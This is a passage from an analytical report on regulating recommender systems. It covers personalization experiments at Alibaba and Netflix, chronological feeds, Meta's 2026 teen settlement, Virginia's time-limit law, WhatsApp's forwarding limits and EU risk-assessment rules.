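The largest reported loss comes from Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer. Tianshu Sun and colleagues describe the experiment on 555,800 customers in *The Value of Personal Data in Internet Commerce*. For half of the customers, the researchers removed all personal data from the recommendation algorithm. Purchases fell by 81%, according to Harvard Business Review (2024).

The experiment switched off personalized recommendations only on the platform's homepage, according to an article from Sun's business school, CKGSB. Customers could presumably still search for products. The 81% is therefore best understood as the loss of purchases through the homepage recommendations, and Alibaba's total sales would have fallen by much less. For instance, if a quarter of purchases began on the homepage and customers made none of the lost ones by another route, total purchases would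 fall by about 20%.

Small niche merchants lost the most and large, well-known merchants lost little, according to USC Marshall's *The Value of Personal Data in Internet Commerce*. Among customers, browsing and buying fell most for women, newer users and people from smaller cities and towns. A rule meant to restrain a large platform could therefore help its largest sellers.

Netflix has estimated how much engagement it would lose with weaker recommenders. In *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2025) built a statistical model of what two million users chose from about 7,000 titles, and used it to predict what those users would do with other recommenders. Engagement here means the chance that a user plays something on a given day.

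| Recommender | Predicted change in engagement | Share kept of the gain over random recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| The current system | 0 | 100% |
| A simple personalized method from around 2015 | −4% | 75% |
| The most popular titles for everyone | −12% | 25% |
| Random titles | −16% | 0% |

So a recommender about ten years out of date would keep three quarters of the benefit, while popularity ranking would keep only a quarter. This suggests that if regulators limited how sophisticated personalization can be, it would cost a company like Netflix much less than a ban. But such a rule would be hard to write, and nobody has shown that the older method is any safer.

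These are predictions, not results from a trial of each recommender. Zielnicki and colleagues checked the model with a five-week experiment that showed some kinds of title more often and others less. The model's predictions of what people would watch instead correlated at 0.86 with what they actually watched. The researchers think the predicted losses are probably too small, because people would come to trust worse recommendations less.

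The model predicts that popularity ranking would also concentrate viewing, raising the Herfindahl–Hirschman index by 42.5%. This index is the sum of the squares of each title's share of viewing, so it rises when a few titles dominate. Large sellers on Alibaba similarly gained exposure.

A second Netflix study, *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026), measured a much milder restriction. In a 60-day experiment on 8.56 million subscribers in early 2025, a holdout group kept the recommender as it was at the start, while everyone else received each improvement as Netflix released it. The improvements raised viewing by 0.37% and days with at least one play by 0.21%. Freezing the recommender for two months therefore reduced viewing only slightly, although small losses add up if a freeze lasts for years. In 2015, Netflix's engineers valued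 the step from popularity ranking to the simple personalized method at more than $1 billion, and the company's internal estimates put the value of the decade of improvements since then at a similar amount.

### Why lost engagement is not lost welfare

The studies measure different things, so their percentages can't be compared directly:

| Study | What fell | Size of the fall | What the figure leaves out |
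|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, 2020 | Daily time on the platform | 21% | Whether people valued the time, and what they did instead |
| Alibaba | Purchases after losing personalized homepage recommendations | 81% | Purchases by other routes, and whether people needed the goods |
| Netflix, popularity ranking | Chance of playing something on a given day | 12% | How much people enjoyed what they played |

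Suppose someone watches ten short videos a day, is glad about six and regrets four. If each good video counts as +1 and each regretted one as −1, the day scores 2. A weaker recommender cuts the number of videos to eight, a 20% drop in engagement. The same drop raises the score to 4 if the person would have regretted the two lost videos, and lowers it to 0 if they would have enjoyed them.

Some evidence suggests that people lose little when they use a feed less. On X, wellbeing did not change whether people switched to or from the personalized feed. In a field experiment on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, researchers paid one group to turn personalization off for four weeks and another to stop using the app. *Algorithm-driven Personalization and Digital Addiction* (2022) reports that the first group used Douyin less afterwards, thought worse of it and felt more efficient at work or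 study. The group that gave up the app went back to its old habits and reported worse mental health. This is mildly encouraging for a rule that weakens the feed but leaves the app available. However, participants estimated their own efficiency, and people who know they are in a study of addictive feeds may exaggerate the benefit.

On Netflix, the lost viewing probably had some value. With the improved recommender, users finished 1.3% more titles and gave 0.57% more positive ratings. The average title was about as good a match as before. But Aridor and colleagues also found that people choose worse-matched titles as they watch more, so a weaker recommender may first reduce the viewing people value least.

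Engagement can also understate a loss. Suppose popularity ranking leads someone to watch a hit film they find tolerable, when personalized ranking would have found them a documentary they loved. They have still played something that day, so the 12% doesn't include their disappointment. Zielnicki and colleagues say several mechanisms could produce their results, each with different implications for consumers, and they make no precise claim about welfare.

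The effect of switching off personalized ranking probably depends a good deal on how the service makes money. Netflix charges a subscription, so it has some reason to care whether people are glad they watched. A service that sells advertising also earns money from time users regret spending. Netflix's losses are therefore not a good estimate of what users of an advertising-funded feed would lose.

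### Do people want a chronological feed?

Platform executives often say that users ask for chronological feeds and then like them less in tests. In the technology newsletter Platformer, *How the chronological feed is making a comeback* says that "users mostly hate them", and *How chronological feeds build trust* says that almost everyone prefers personalization but argues that platforms should build the alternatives anyway.

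The experiments give this view only partial support. Both the Facebook study and Twitter's internal tests found that people use chronological feeds less, but time spent is the measure in dispute. When Milli's team asked directly, users preferred the ranked tweets by only 0.06 standard deviations, and they preferred the chronological ones when the subject was politics. In the X experiment, 24% of active users had already chosen the chronological feed, a fairly large minority given that X set the algorithmic feed by default and people had to find the setting themselves.

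A better objection is that chronological feeds reward whoever posts most. Suppose a user follows 50 accounts, of which 48 post once a day and two post 40 times a day. The two busy accounts produce 80 of the 128 daily posts in the feed, or 62.5%. If one of them doubles its output, its share rises from 31% to 48%, even if nobody wants to read its posts. Posting time and frequency are easier to manipulate than engagement, because an account can post more without persuading anyone to react.

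The X data are consistent with chronological feeds favoring accounts that post often. News organizations, which tend to post often, supplied 27% of the posts in chronological feeds but 11% in algorithmic ones. Many people would welcome that result, but a shop that posts its catalogue every hour would get the same advantage.

A platform can fix much of this without personal data. If the feed showed at most one post a day from each account, the two busy accounts in the example would together make up 4% of it. The DSA would allow such a rule. The feeds in the Facebook and X experiments were simpler than this, so a well-designed non-personalized feed might do better than either.

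### What the experiments cannot show

All of the experiments on social media changed the feeds of a small share of users while everyone else kept the usual ranking. In the 2020 study, participants with chronological feeds still saw posts from friends whose feeds were ranked. If ranking made those friends angrier, or showed them a rumour that they passed on, it still affected the participants through their friends' posts.

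A small trial of chronological feeds could greatly understate the effect of switching everyone to them. Suppose that each person who sees a rumour passes it to 1.2 new people on average if everyone has a ranked feed, and to 0.8 if everyone has a chronological one. A rumour that starts with ten people would reach about 10/(1 − 0.8) = 50 people in a fully chronological network before dying out, but in a ranked network it would keep growing until it ran out of new people to reach. If a trial puts 1% of users on chronological feeds, the average is still 0.99 × 1.2 + 0.01 × 0.8 = 1.196, so the rumour keeps growing and reaches many of the people in the trial. The researchers would find a modest effect, although switching everyone would have stopped the rumour almost completely. A small trial could also overstate the benefit, if spam spread once every feed was open to it.

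The trials also can't show how creators would respond if every feed changed. A publisher or a political party has no reason to change what it posts because 1% of its audience has a different feed. If a law changed every feed, publishers would stop writing for the reply predictor and might start posting every ten minutes. The trials miss this possible benefit of the rule, as well as most of the spam that critics predict. The political scientist Kevin Munger calls this a fundamental limitation, since even a huge experiment can't alter a platform's history or its effects on the people who make the content. He objects to assuming that platforms have no effect until someone proves otherwise.

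Another limit is time, since three months is short compared with the decade or more that many participants had already spent on Facebook. Talia Stroud and Joshua Tucker, who led the project's academic team, said in the University of Texas at Austin summary that they don't know why attitudes stayed the same, but that the changes to the feeds may not have lasted long enough. The results on X give this some support, because the algorithm influences which accounts people follow, and that influence continues after ranking is switched off. A few weeks may be too short for people to change whom they follow.

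The commercial estimates would change too if a rule applied to every platform. People in the trial who lost their ranked Facebook feed could turn to TikTok and YouTube, which still had theirs. If all three had to drop personalization, fewer people would have a reason to leave, and time spent on Facebook would probably fall less than it did in the trial.

Researchers could get closer to an answer by switching off ranking for whole communities at once, so that most of a participant's friends are in the same group. Prithvi Iyer notes that the 2020 study would have needed a design like this to rule out influence through friends. The design would still miss any effect on creators with a national audience, because they would keep writing for the ranked feeds everywhere else.

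## Ceilings on time, notifications and sharing

A usage ceiling limits how much engagement a system can obtain without changing its ranking formula or user data. A platform under a two-hour daily limit can still maximize engagement during those two hours. In terms of mild optimization, each choice of post is as extreme as before, but the system makes fewer choices.

A ceiling gives some protection by reducing the number of choices the system makes. If the harms of separate posts add up and each has a known maximum, halving the number of posts halves the worst possible total. A ceiling can protect people more when harm depends on a combination of posts. In the earlier example, five angry posts in a row did harm but one did not, so a limit of four posts per session would prevent that harm. But a ceiling offers little protection against a single very harmful post, such as the false rumour that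 a maximizer always shows first.

### Meta's settlement with the states

On 26 August 2026, Meta settled a case in which state attorneys general accused it of designing Facebook and Instagram to encourage excessive use by children and teenagers. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) reports that a trial had begun in Oakland, California, less than ten days earlier. Meta admitted no wrongdoing. The main agreement covers 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026), and Texas made a separate one. A judge had approved the settlement by 27 August.

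Meta's *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026) lists the terms. These are the ones that affect how much people under 18 use the apps:

| Subject | Rule |
|---|---|
| Daily time | Two hours in total across Facebook and Instagram, unless a parent lifts the limit |
| Night | By default, no posting and no viewing of feeds, stories or short videos from midnight to 6 a.m. |
| School hours | By default, no push notifications from 8 a.m. to 3 p.m., except for direct messages and safety or security alerts |
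| Prompts | One after every 15 minutes of continuous use, and others when the day's total reaches 60 and 90 minutes |
| Ranking | Teenagers can choose a non-personalized feed as their default, and parents can require it |
| Autoplay | Teenagers can turn it off, and parents can require this |
| Like counts | Hidden by default |

Most of the terms last ten years. The first three rows are true ceilings, but users can ignore the prompts to stop. The daily limit applies to combined time on both apps, and across several accounts if Meta detects that they belong to one person. It resets daily, whereas New Mexico's limit of 90 hours a month would allow very heavy use on one day after a week of light use.

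Direct messages are exempt from all three ceilings so that teenagers can stay in touch with friends and family. The exemption is sensible, but it gives Meta a reason to move more of the apps' engaging features into messages.

The settlement does little to weaken the ranking during the two hours it allows. It leaves Meta's core recommendation business largely intact, as Swift and Dinzeo (2026) note in *Meta's $17bn settlement with US states puts TikTok, Snap, YouTube on notice*. Jennifer King of Stanford told Bansal and Hendrix that the settlement doesn't address infinite scroll either. Like every opt-out, the non-personalized option is weak because few people change their settings. In *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids* (Jackson, 2026), Mariana Olaizola Rosenblat of New York University calls the option a major missed opportunity and says it applies only to the home feed.

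An independent auditor, approved by both Meta and the states, will have access to raw data and internal documents. If the auditor finds a material weakness, Meta must draw up a plan to correct it, but the auditor's recommendations are otherwise not binding. Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a nonprofit, expects that the states will have to keep the audit reports confidential, so parents may never learn how well the limits work. According to Fortune (2026), the audits run for five years, about half as long as most of the limits.

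### A payment that depends on competitors

Meta will pay up to about $18 billion over ten years, including the money for Texas. About $12.7 billion is certain. By Meta's account, it will owe the other $5.3 billion only if YouTube and TikTok adopt a one-hour daily limit, a night block and age checks, and each pays a matching $5.3 billion. Half of Meta's additional $5.3 billion depends on each company's payment. If both agreed, the states would collect about $15.9 billion more, which gives them a strong financial reason to pursue Meta's competitors.

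Bansal and Hendrix, who cite the settlement itself, include Snap among the competitors. They add that Meta will lengthen its night block and shorten its two-hour daily limit if these companies accept equivalent obligations.

Meta's stated reason is that teenagers who face restrictions on one app "simply move to another". Suppose only Instagram has a ceiling, which cuts a teenager's time there by an hour a day, and the teenager spends 40 of those minutes on TikTok instead. Meta loses the full hour, but the teenager's total use falls by only 20 minutes.

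Meta gives no figures for how much teenagers switch to other apps, and the evidence from adults is mixed. When researchers gave Instagram users a chronological feed in 2020, the users spent more time on TikTok and YouTube. But *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (Allcott et al., 2020) found that Americans paid to deactivate Facebook for four weeks in 2018 spent less time online overall and more time watching television and seeing family and friends. TikTok had only just arrived in the United States then, so a similar trial today might find more switching.

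Meta published an open letter urging YouTube and TikTok to join, even though their agreement would trigger a conditional payment of $5.3 billion by Meta, or about $530 million a year. Taken at face value, the letter suggests that Meta would rather pay that much than compete with apps that have no ceiling. But the deal would also cost each competitor at least as much, which gives Meta another reason to want it. Rossini (2026), in *Meta's $17 billion teen safety settlement is really a 1% tax*, calls it an attempt to "box in" TikTok and YouTube.

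Meta may not expect to pay any of the conditional part. It told investors to expect a legal charge of about $10 billion, which is roughly the present value of the guaranteed $12.7 billion alone, assuming ten equal instalments and a 5% interest rate.

### Virginia's one-hour limit

Virginia tried to impose a time limit on every large social media company through SB 854, which its legislature passed unanimously. The bill limits users under 16 to one hour a day on each service unless a parent raises or lowers the limit. Companies that don't correct a violation within 30 days face penalties of up to $7,500 per violation. Because the limit applies to each service separately, a teenager with four apps could still spend four hours a day on them.

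The law took effect on 1 January 2026, but a federal judge blocked it on 27 February, before any known enforcement. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2026) accepts that the state has a compelling interest in protecting children. But the judge concluded that the law treated speech differently according to its subject, because it exempted services that consist mainly of news, sports, entertainment or shopping, and those whose content the provider selects. Such a law is valid only if it is the least restrictive way to achieve a compelling aim, and the judge thought that Virginia could instead help parents use the controls they already have.

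She also thought the law restricted too much. A child could not watch a church service on YouTube for more than an hour without a parent's consent, but could watch an equally long religious programme on a streaming service. Adults would have to prove their age before reading or watching anything on the covered platforms.

The exemptions for worthwhile material thus made the ceiling harder to defend, but without them it would block even more of that material. Dropping them might not make the law constitutional, because the judge found that it would probably fail even the less strict test for rules that don't depend on content. Virginia had argued that its limit was a default that parents could change. The judge replied that a state may enforce a parent's ban, but may not impose its own and leave parents to override it.

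Virginia appealed, and in August a divided appeals court refused to let it enforce the law during the appeal (MediaPost's *Appeals Court Rejects Virginia Bid To Enforce Social Media Time Limits*, 2026). At a hearing on 28 October, one appeals judge said the law had a "big brother atmosphere" (Law360's *4th Circ. Judge Sees 'Big Brother' In Va. Social Media Limits*). The court had not ruled by early December. A different appeals court let Florida enforce its own restrictions on children's social media that October (Law360's *11th Circ. Says Fla. Can Enforce Social Media Teen Ban*), so the Supreme Court may eventually have to settle how far states can go.

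NetChoice, which sued Virginia, compares the limit to forcing people to read a book in one-hour chunks. Meta, a NetChoice member, agreed to a two-hour limit in a settlement six months after NetChoice won the injunction. A company can agree to a limit that a state might be unable to impose by law. Kate Ruane of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Jackson that it isn't clear whether users who object to the settlement can legally challenge it.

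### Passing as an adult

A ceiling for minors depends on knowing which users are minors. Within a year, Meta must be able to tell children under 13, teenagers and adults apart with a specified accuracy, even when a teenager has given an adult's date of birth. Ruane worries that this will require collecting far more data about every user.

Even a fairly accurate age check makes many mistakes. Suppose a platform has 1,000 teenagers and 9,000 adults, and the check misclassifies 5% of each group. It then gives 50 teenagers unlimited access and puts 450 adults under a teenager's limits. Almost a third of the people under the limits are adults.

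The 50 teenagers who get past the check could reduce the ceiling's effect by more than 5%, because those with the most to lose from a ceiling will try hardest to avoid it. If 100 of the 1,000 teenagers use the app for four hours a day and the rest for less than two, a two-hour limit should remove 200 hours of use a day. If all 50 who get past the check are heavy users, it removes only 100 hours, so an evasion rate of 5% halves the effect.

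### What time limits have achieved

China has the longest experience with compulsory limits. In 2019 it limited minors to 90 minutes of online games on ordinary days and three hours on public holidays. In 2021 it cut this to one hour, from 8 to 9 p.m., and only on Fridays, weekends and public holidays.

David Zendle and colleagues (2023) studied the 2019 limits in *No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming in one segment of the video games industry*. They analysed more than 7 billion hours of play from over 2 billion accounts in China and defined heavy play as more than four hours a day on six days a week. After the rules took effect, an account was 1.14 times as likely to show heavy play in a given week. The researchers had decided in advance that anything less than a doubling was too small to matter, so they reported no meaningful change.

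The data did not separate minors from adults, so the rules may have had an effect that the researchers couldn't see. If minors made up a fifth of heavy players and the rules halved heavy play among them, the total would fall by only 10%, and a general rise in gaming could easily hide that. But a child who reached the limit in one game and moved to another would have appeared as two moderate players, which should have made the rules look more effective than they were. The study did not cover the much stricter 2021 rules.

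The evidence is clearer for limits that people set for themselves. In *Digital Addiction* (2022), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song gave some of about 2,000 American adults an app for setting daily limits on other apps on their phones. Over 12 weeks, these people spent 22 fewer minutes a day on social media, web browsing and YouTube, a 16% reduction. The researchers also paid a group to cut its use temporarily, and its use stayed lower after the payments ended. From these results, the researchers estimated that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use.

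This is good evidence that many adults want a ceiling and will at least partly keep to it. It is weaker evidence for a compulsory ceiling, because people who choose a limit have no reason to look for a way around it.

Allcott and colleagues (2025) compared people who deactivated an app for six weeks during the 2020 US election period with people who deactivated it for one. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* reports that the longer break improved mood by 0.060 standard deviations for Facebook users and 0.041 for Instagram users, enough to move a person from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. A two-hour limit removes much less use than deactivation does, so its average effect on adults would probably be even smaller. It could still be large for the heaviest users, or for teenagers, whom the study did not cover.

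### Getting more from each minute

A system with fewer minutes can still maximize what it gets from each of them. Recall the feed that has to choose between a friend's holiday photos and a stranger's taunt. Full-strength ranking always picks the taunt, which 20% of users are glad to have seen. Ranking at half strength raises this to 32.5%. Suppose a teenager spends four hours a day on this feed and sees one post a minute, each chosen from such a pair:

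| Rule | Posts seen | Glad to have seen | Not glad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-strength ranking, no ceiling | 240 | 48 | 192 |
| Full-strength ranking, two-hour ceiling | 120 | 24 | 96 |
| Half-strength ranking, no ceiling | 240 | 78 | 162 |
| Half-strength ranking, two-hour ceiling | 120 | 39 | 81 |

The ceiling removes good and bad posts in equal proportion, so the feed is just as poor as before and there is less of it. Whether that is an improvement depends on what the teenager does with the other two hours. Weakening the ranking changes the mix instead. (The table assumes that it doesn't also change the time spent, although in practice it probably would.)

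The platform may also respond to the ceiling. Suppose it earns money from advertisements and can choose how many to show per hour. Each additional ad per hour makes the teenager want to leave 20 minutes earlier:

minutes wanted = 480 − 20 × ads per hour

Without a ceiling, the platform does best with 12 ads per hour. The teenager then stays for 240 minutes and sees 48 ads. Showing 13 per hour would shorten the visit to 220 minutes and bring the total slightly below 48. Under a two-hour ceiling, the visit can't last longer than 120 minutes anyway, so the platform can show up to 18 ads per hour without shortening it further. Above 18, the teenager wants to leave before the two hours are up.

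| Ceiling | Minutes used | Most profitable ads per hour | Ads seen per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 240 | 12 | 48 |
| Two hours | 120 | 18 | 36 |
| One hour | 60 | 21 | 21 |

The two-hour ceiling halves the time but reduces the ads by only a quarter. If r is the time allowed as a fraction of the time people would otherwise spend, the platform in this model keeps a share r × (2 − r) of its ads. Small cuts in time therefore remove very few ads, and a ceiling that cuts time by 10% cuts ads by only 1%.

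The same reasoning applies to anything that earns money or engagement now but tires people later, such as offers to buy things or posts that make people angry. When use is unlimited, a platform has some reason to hold back, because an exhausted user leaves, but a time limit weakens that reason. In a real market, competition from other apps would restore some of it, because a teenager who is tired of ads can spend the permitted two hours elsewhere.

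A regulator could deal with the problem by also limiting what a platform may do within the time allowed, such as setting a maximum number of ads per hour. None of the terms in Meta's summary sets such a limit.

### A bedtime campaign that kept people awake

Reminders to stop can have a more surprising result, because recommender systems learn from how people respond to the reminders. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) examines a campaign on one of China's largest short-video platforms, which has more than 400 million daily users. The platform asked 28 celebrities to record friendly videos, mostly under 30 seconds long, telling viewers it was late and time to sleep.

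For a week in spring 2022, the platform added a small bonus to these videos' ranking scores between 1 and 5 a.m. for a random tenth of its users. The bonus stopped once a user received one of the videos, so it changed at most one recommendation per person. The researchers then compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 who saw the ordinary ranking.

The campaign backfired. During that week, the group with the bonus used the app 14.75% more between 1 and 5 a.m. and 2.18% more overall. Only 18.5% of this group received a reminder, compared with 2.3% of the other group. The researchers estimate that late-night use rose by 93% among people who saw a reminder because of the campaign.

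Total use stayed about 1% higher for six weeks after the campaign, and late-night use was still 3.6% higher in the eighth week. Users who never opened the app at night showed no change, which suggests that the bonus worked as designed and the two groups were comparable.

Luo and colleagues attribute the result to accidental exploration. The recommender had been showing some people too little celebrity content to detect that they liked it. The campaign put a celebrity in their feed, they watched, and the recommender used their viewing to choose later videos. Their feeds changed well beyond the reminders. For instance, the share of videos about games rose by nearly 4% and stayed there, while the share about books fell by more than 2%.

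The random assignment makes the rise in use convincing, but the explanation is less certain. Games gained much more than celebrity entertainment, which is odd if the recommender mainly learned that people like celebrities. Luo and colleagues point out that the gains were larger for subjects that tend to appear alongside celebrity content. People who stay up later might also get more videos about games because of the hour. Users became more likely to play what the feed offered in almost every category, which could mean that the recommender matched their tastes better or that the campaign changed them.

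The finding matters for Meta's prompts because they interrupt a session without ending it. If the recommender records which videos keep people watching after a prompt, it can learn to show more of them at that moment. The effect may be much weaker than with the celebrity videos, since a prompt doesn't reveal a taste for any particular subject. A full block at night is safer during those hours, because the recommender shows no videos and so has no responses to learn from.

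A platform could also be required to keep users' responses to prompts out of its training data, although those responses would be hard to separate from everything else the user does that evening. Luo and colleagues recommend judging such interventions by their long-term effects on the whole system. That means withholding the prompts from some users and comparing their total use with that of other users for months.

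### Limits on forwarding

WhatsApp's ceilings apply to forwarding because it doesn't rank messages in a feed. In 2018 it limited users to forwarding a message to 20 chats at a time, or five in India, and in January 2019 it extended the limit of five to everyone. Since April 2020, users can forward a message to only one chat at a time if it has passed through a chain of five or more forwards. These limits resemble Minnesota's abandoned limits on accounts, but they apply to each forward rather than to a day's activity.

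WhatsApp said that the limit of five reduced forwarding by about 25% worldwide, and that the stricter rule reduced highly forwarded messages by 70%. These company figures don't measure how much misinformation disappeared. Users can also get around these limits by copying a message into a new one, which WhatsApp doesn't count as forwarded.

A simple model shows when such a limit can stop a rumour. Suppose everyone who forwards it sends it to the maximum number of chats, each chat has one reader, and each reader forwards it with probability p. One forwarder then produces, on average, this many more:

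new forwarders = limit × p

As before, a rumour keeps growing only if this number is above 1.

| Limit | Ordinary rumour (p = 0.1) | Very catchy rumour (p = 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 chats | 2, grows | 8, grows |
| 5 chats | 0.5, dies out | 2, grows |
| 1 chat | 0.1, dies out | 0.4, dies out |

WhatsApp's forwarding limit of five stops ordinary rumours but only slows catchy ones. Philipe de Freitas Melo and colleagues (2019) reached a similar conclusion in *Can WhatsApp Counter Misinformation by Limiting Message Forwarding?* Using an epidemic model and data from public groups in Brazil, India and Indonesia, they found that the limit could delay the spread considerably but could not stop highly viral content from spreading through public groups.

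Groups also weaken the stricter rule, because one chat can have many readers. If the single permitted chat is a group of 50, even the ordinary rumour produces 50 × 0.1 = 5 new forwarders. Limiting how many people a forward can reach would be more reliable than limiting the number of chats.

Forwarding limits, like quantilizers, restrict how much any one item can be multiplied, without anyone having to identify which items are harmful. This suits WhatsApp, which can't read its users' encrypted messages. The multiplication also compounds in both cases. Forwarding to 20 new chats each time can reach 160,000 chats in the fourth round, while forwarding to five can reach 625.

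Limits that ignore content also slow useful messages. Brookings' *Senator Klobuchar “nudges” social media companies to improve content moderation* discusses a US bill that would have had scientists study such measures, including reasonable limits on sharing, before regulators made any of them compulsory. It cites Daphne Keller's point that a numerical limit on spread would have held back the videos of George Floyd's death along with the latest false claim about COVID. It argues that lawmakers really want rules that slow harmful posts and let important news through. Such rules would have to treat posts differently based on their content, so they would lose the simplicity and much of the legal appeal of a content-neutral limit.

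## Limits on how fast an objective may change

The bedtime campaign on the Chinese video platform lasted one week, but it still affected late-night use in the eighth week. A platform that adjusts its ranking every month would have made another change or two by then, and its staff would struggle to tell which change was keeping people up. Limiting how fast an objective may change gives a company or regulator time to see how one objective affects people before another replaces it.

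### Harm that arrives after the next change

Suppose a platform changes its ranking weights at the start of every month. Each change makes the feed more gripping and raises daily visits by 1 point at once. Six months later, the same change starts to cost 2 points as tired users drift away. The company tests each change for two weeks before adopting it. (All the numbers are invented.)

| End of month | Changes made | Changes whose harm has appeared | Daily visits compared with the start |
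|---|---|---|---|
| January | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| June | 6 | 0 | +6 |
| July | 7 | 1 | +5 |
| December | 12 | 6 | 0 |
| June of the next year | 18 | 12 | −6 |

Every test correctly measures a gain of 1 point over its two weeks. When visits start to fall in July, new changes are still passing their tests, so the staff may well blame a competitor or the summer holidays. If they suspect the ranking, any of seven changes could be the cause. Even if they stopped making changes then, visits would keep falling until the following January, to 7 points below the start, because the other six changes have yet to reduce visits.

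If the company had to wait seven months between changes, it would have made only the January change. In July, visits would have dropped to 1 point below their starting level, and only one ranking change could have caused the drop.

A speed limit needs to restrict the size of changes as well as their frequency, because a company allowed only two changes a year could make two enormous ones. Suppose no change may make any post more than 1.5 times as likely to appear. If harm takes six months to become visible, six monthly changes could still multiply a post's chances by 1.5^6, or about 11.4, before anyone sees the harm from the first. That is slightly more than the factor of 10 that a quantilizer with q = 0.1 allows. With one change every six months, the factor is 1.5. This kind of speed limit restricts optimization strength, but loosens as evidence comes in. It also suits the search for a turning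 point, since each step has to last long enough for the target to respond.

The DSA, the Knight-Georgetown Institute's legislative texts and the US guidance on changes to medical AI all deal with changes to algorithms. None of them sets a maximum number of changes per year or a maximum rate of change. They rely on measurement, assessment before launch or advance approval.

### Holding some users back

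Product teams at large platforms run thousands of experiments a year, according to the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Feeds* (2025), and many platforms already keep a holdout group of users on an old version. Statsig's *Don’t be a Holdout holdout* (2022), a blog post from a company that sells testing software, describes keeping a feature from 1% of users and comparing them with the rest after several months.

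The Knight-Georgetown Institute wants to make such tests compulsory and longer. Under its model text, a platform would run them continuously and keep each group on the old design for at least 12 months. Once a year, the platform would publish the metrics it uses for long-term user value, with the average results for the held-back users and for everyone else. It would also pay for an independent auditor to check the tests and the published figures every year. The institute leaves how the groups are constructed to later rulemaking.

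None of this stops the platform from changing its weights every week for the other 99% of users. The institute is counting on embarrassment to make companies design their feeds differently if the public can see that a year of changes left users less satisfied than the people who didn't get them. This seems plausible for a company that cares about its reputation with users, but the results would come after the harm.

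Twelve months may also be too short. In the timeline above, users excluded from the changes from the start of January would visit less than everyone else in June and the same amount in December. It would take until the second year for the comparison to show that the changes had driven people away.

A single group also shows only the combined effect of a year of changes, so the company can't tell which one was bad. Staggered groups let it isolate each change. If one group misses every change from January onward and another gets the January change but nothing later, the two differ only by the January change. The company can then judge that change properly even though it replaced the January weights long ago. However, staggering keeps more people on old versions, and 12 monthly groups of 1% each would hold back 12% of all users.

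Platform size also matters, because the institute's text is meant for any online platform with a recommender system. On a platform with 100 million users, a 1% group has a million people, and surveying all of them would measure the share who are satisfied to within about 0.1 percentage points. With 10,000 users, the group has 100 people and the margin of error is about 10 points, which would hide almost any realistic effect.

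The harder problem is that held-back users still interact with everyone else. Suppose a new weight on replies lowers users' satisfaction by 3 points through changes to their own feeds and by another 5 because their friends become more quarrelsome. Users with the new feed lose 8 points and held-back users lose 5, so the test shows a difference of only 3.

Facebook's engineers partly remedy this by assigning whole clusters of connected users to the same version. Facebook Research (2021) describes a system that can randomize either individuals or clusters within the same experiment. If 80% of a held-back user's contacts are in the same cluster, only a fifth of the 5 points reaches that user, and the measured difference rises from 3 to 7. *Network experimentation at scale* (2020) presents two case studies where such designs detected significant network effects. Neither the Knight-Georgetown model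 text nor its policy briefs require clusters, although the later rulemaking could.

Even a perfect measurement may come too late to undo the harm. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) lists hysteresis, where an effect persists after its cause has gone, as one reason experiments on individuals can't readily predict long-term effects on a society. X's algorithm had such an effect on which accounts people follow. A change that could have lasting effects like this is worth examining before launch.

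### Risk assessment before a major change

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA), *Regulation (EU) 2022/2065 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), requires very large platforms to assess the systemic risks of their services, including their algorithms, at least once a year. Under Article 34, they must also do so before deploying functionalities "likely to have a critical impact" on those risks. Article 35 requires them to reduce the risks they find.

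The rule has removed one feature from the market. In April 2024 TikTok launched a rewards programme in France and Spain that gave users points for watching videos, liking posts and inviting friends. The European Commission was concerned that TikTok had not first assessed how addictive this might be (EEAS, the EU's diplomatic service, *TikTok commits to permanently withdraw TikTok Lite Rewards programme from the EU*). On 17 April the Commission gave TikTok 24 hours to hand over its assessment. TikTok missed the deadline, and the Commission opened proceedings on 22 April (European Audiovisual Observatory, *European Commission opens proceedings against TikTok*). TikTok suspended the programme almost immediately. On 5 August the Commission made binding TikTok's promise to withdraw the programme permanently and not to launch another that would get around the withdrawal (European Audiovisual Observatory,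 *TikTok to permanently withdraw TikTok Lite rewards programme from the EU*).

The programme was easy to act against because it had a name, a launch date and an obvious purpose. A new ranking weight may have a larger effect without any of these, and it isn't clear when a changed weight counts as a new functionality with a critical impact. A case against X may help settle this. In January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation into whether X had properly assessed the risks of adding functions of its chatbot, Grok, to the platform (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). It also widened an older investigation to cover X's switch to a recommender system based on Grok (Advanced Television, *EC probes Grok, X*).

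X let users ask Grok to alter photographs of real people, and users generated at least 23,000 sexual abuse images of children. According to *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026), none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok as a risk. One rated the spread of such images on X as a "low risk item". Vergnolle wants the European Commission to rule that a platform must include integrated services in its risk assessment. More than ten months after the investigation opened, the Commission had not decided.

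The company writes the assessment itself, and Article 34 sets no waiting period between finishing it and launching the change. Platforms must send the finished reports to the Commission at once, but have until three months after receiving their audit report to publish them (DSA Observatory's *The wait is (almost) over! First risk assessment and audit reports*). *From First to Second Iteration*, by the civil society groups Liberties and EPD, compares the first two rounds of reports on elections and public debate and finds little substantive development between them.

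Regulators can challenge a poor assessment, though slowly. On 6 November 2026 the Commission made a preliminary finding that TikTok had not adequately assessed how its "For You" feed leads people into long runs of similar videos about sadness, isolation or body image. TikTok and other platforms with similar feeds had been recommending videos this way for years. Isola (2026) points out in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* that the finding could also matter to those other platforms.

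### Staged release and the GPT-4o update

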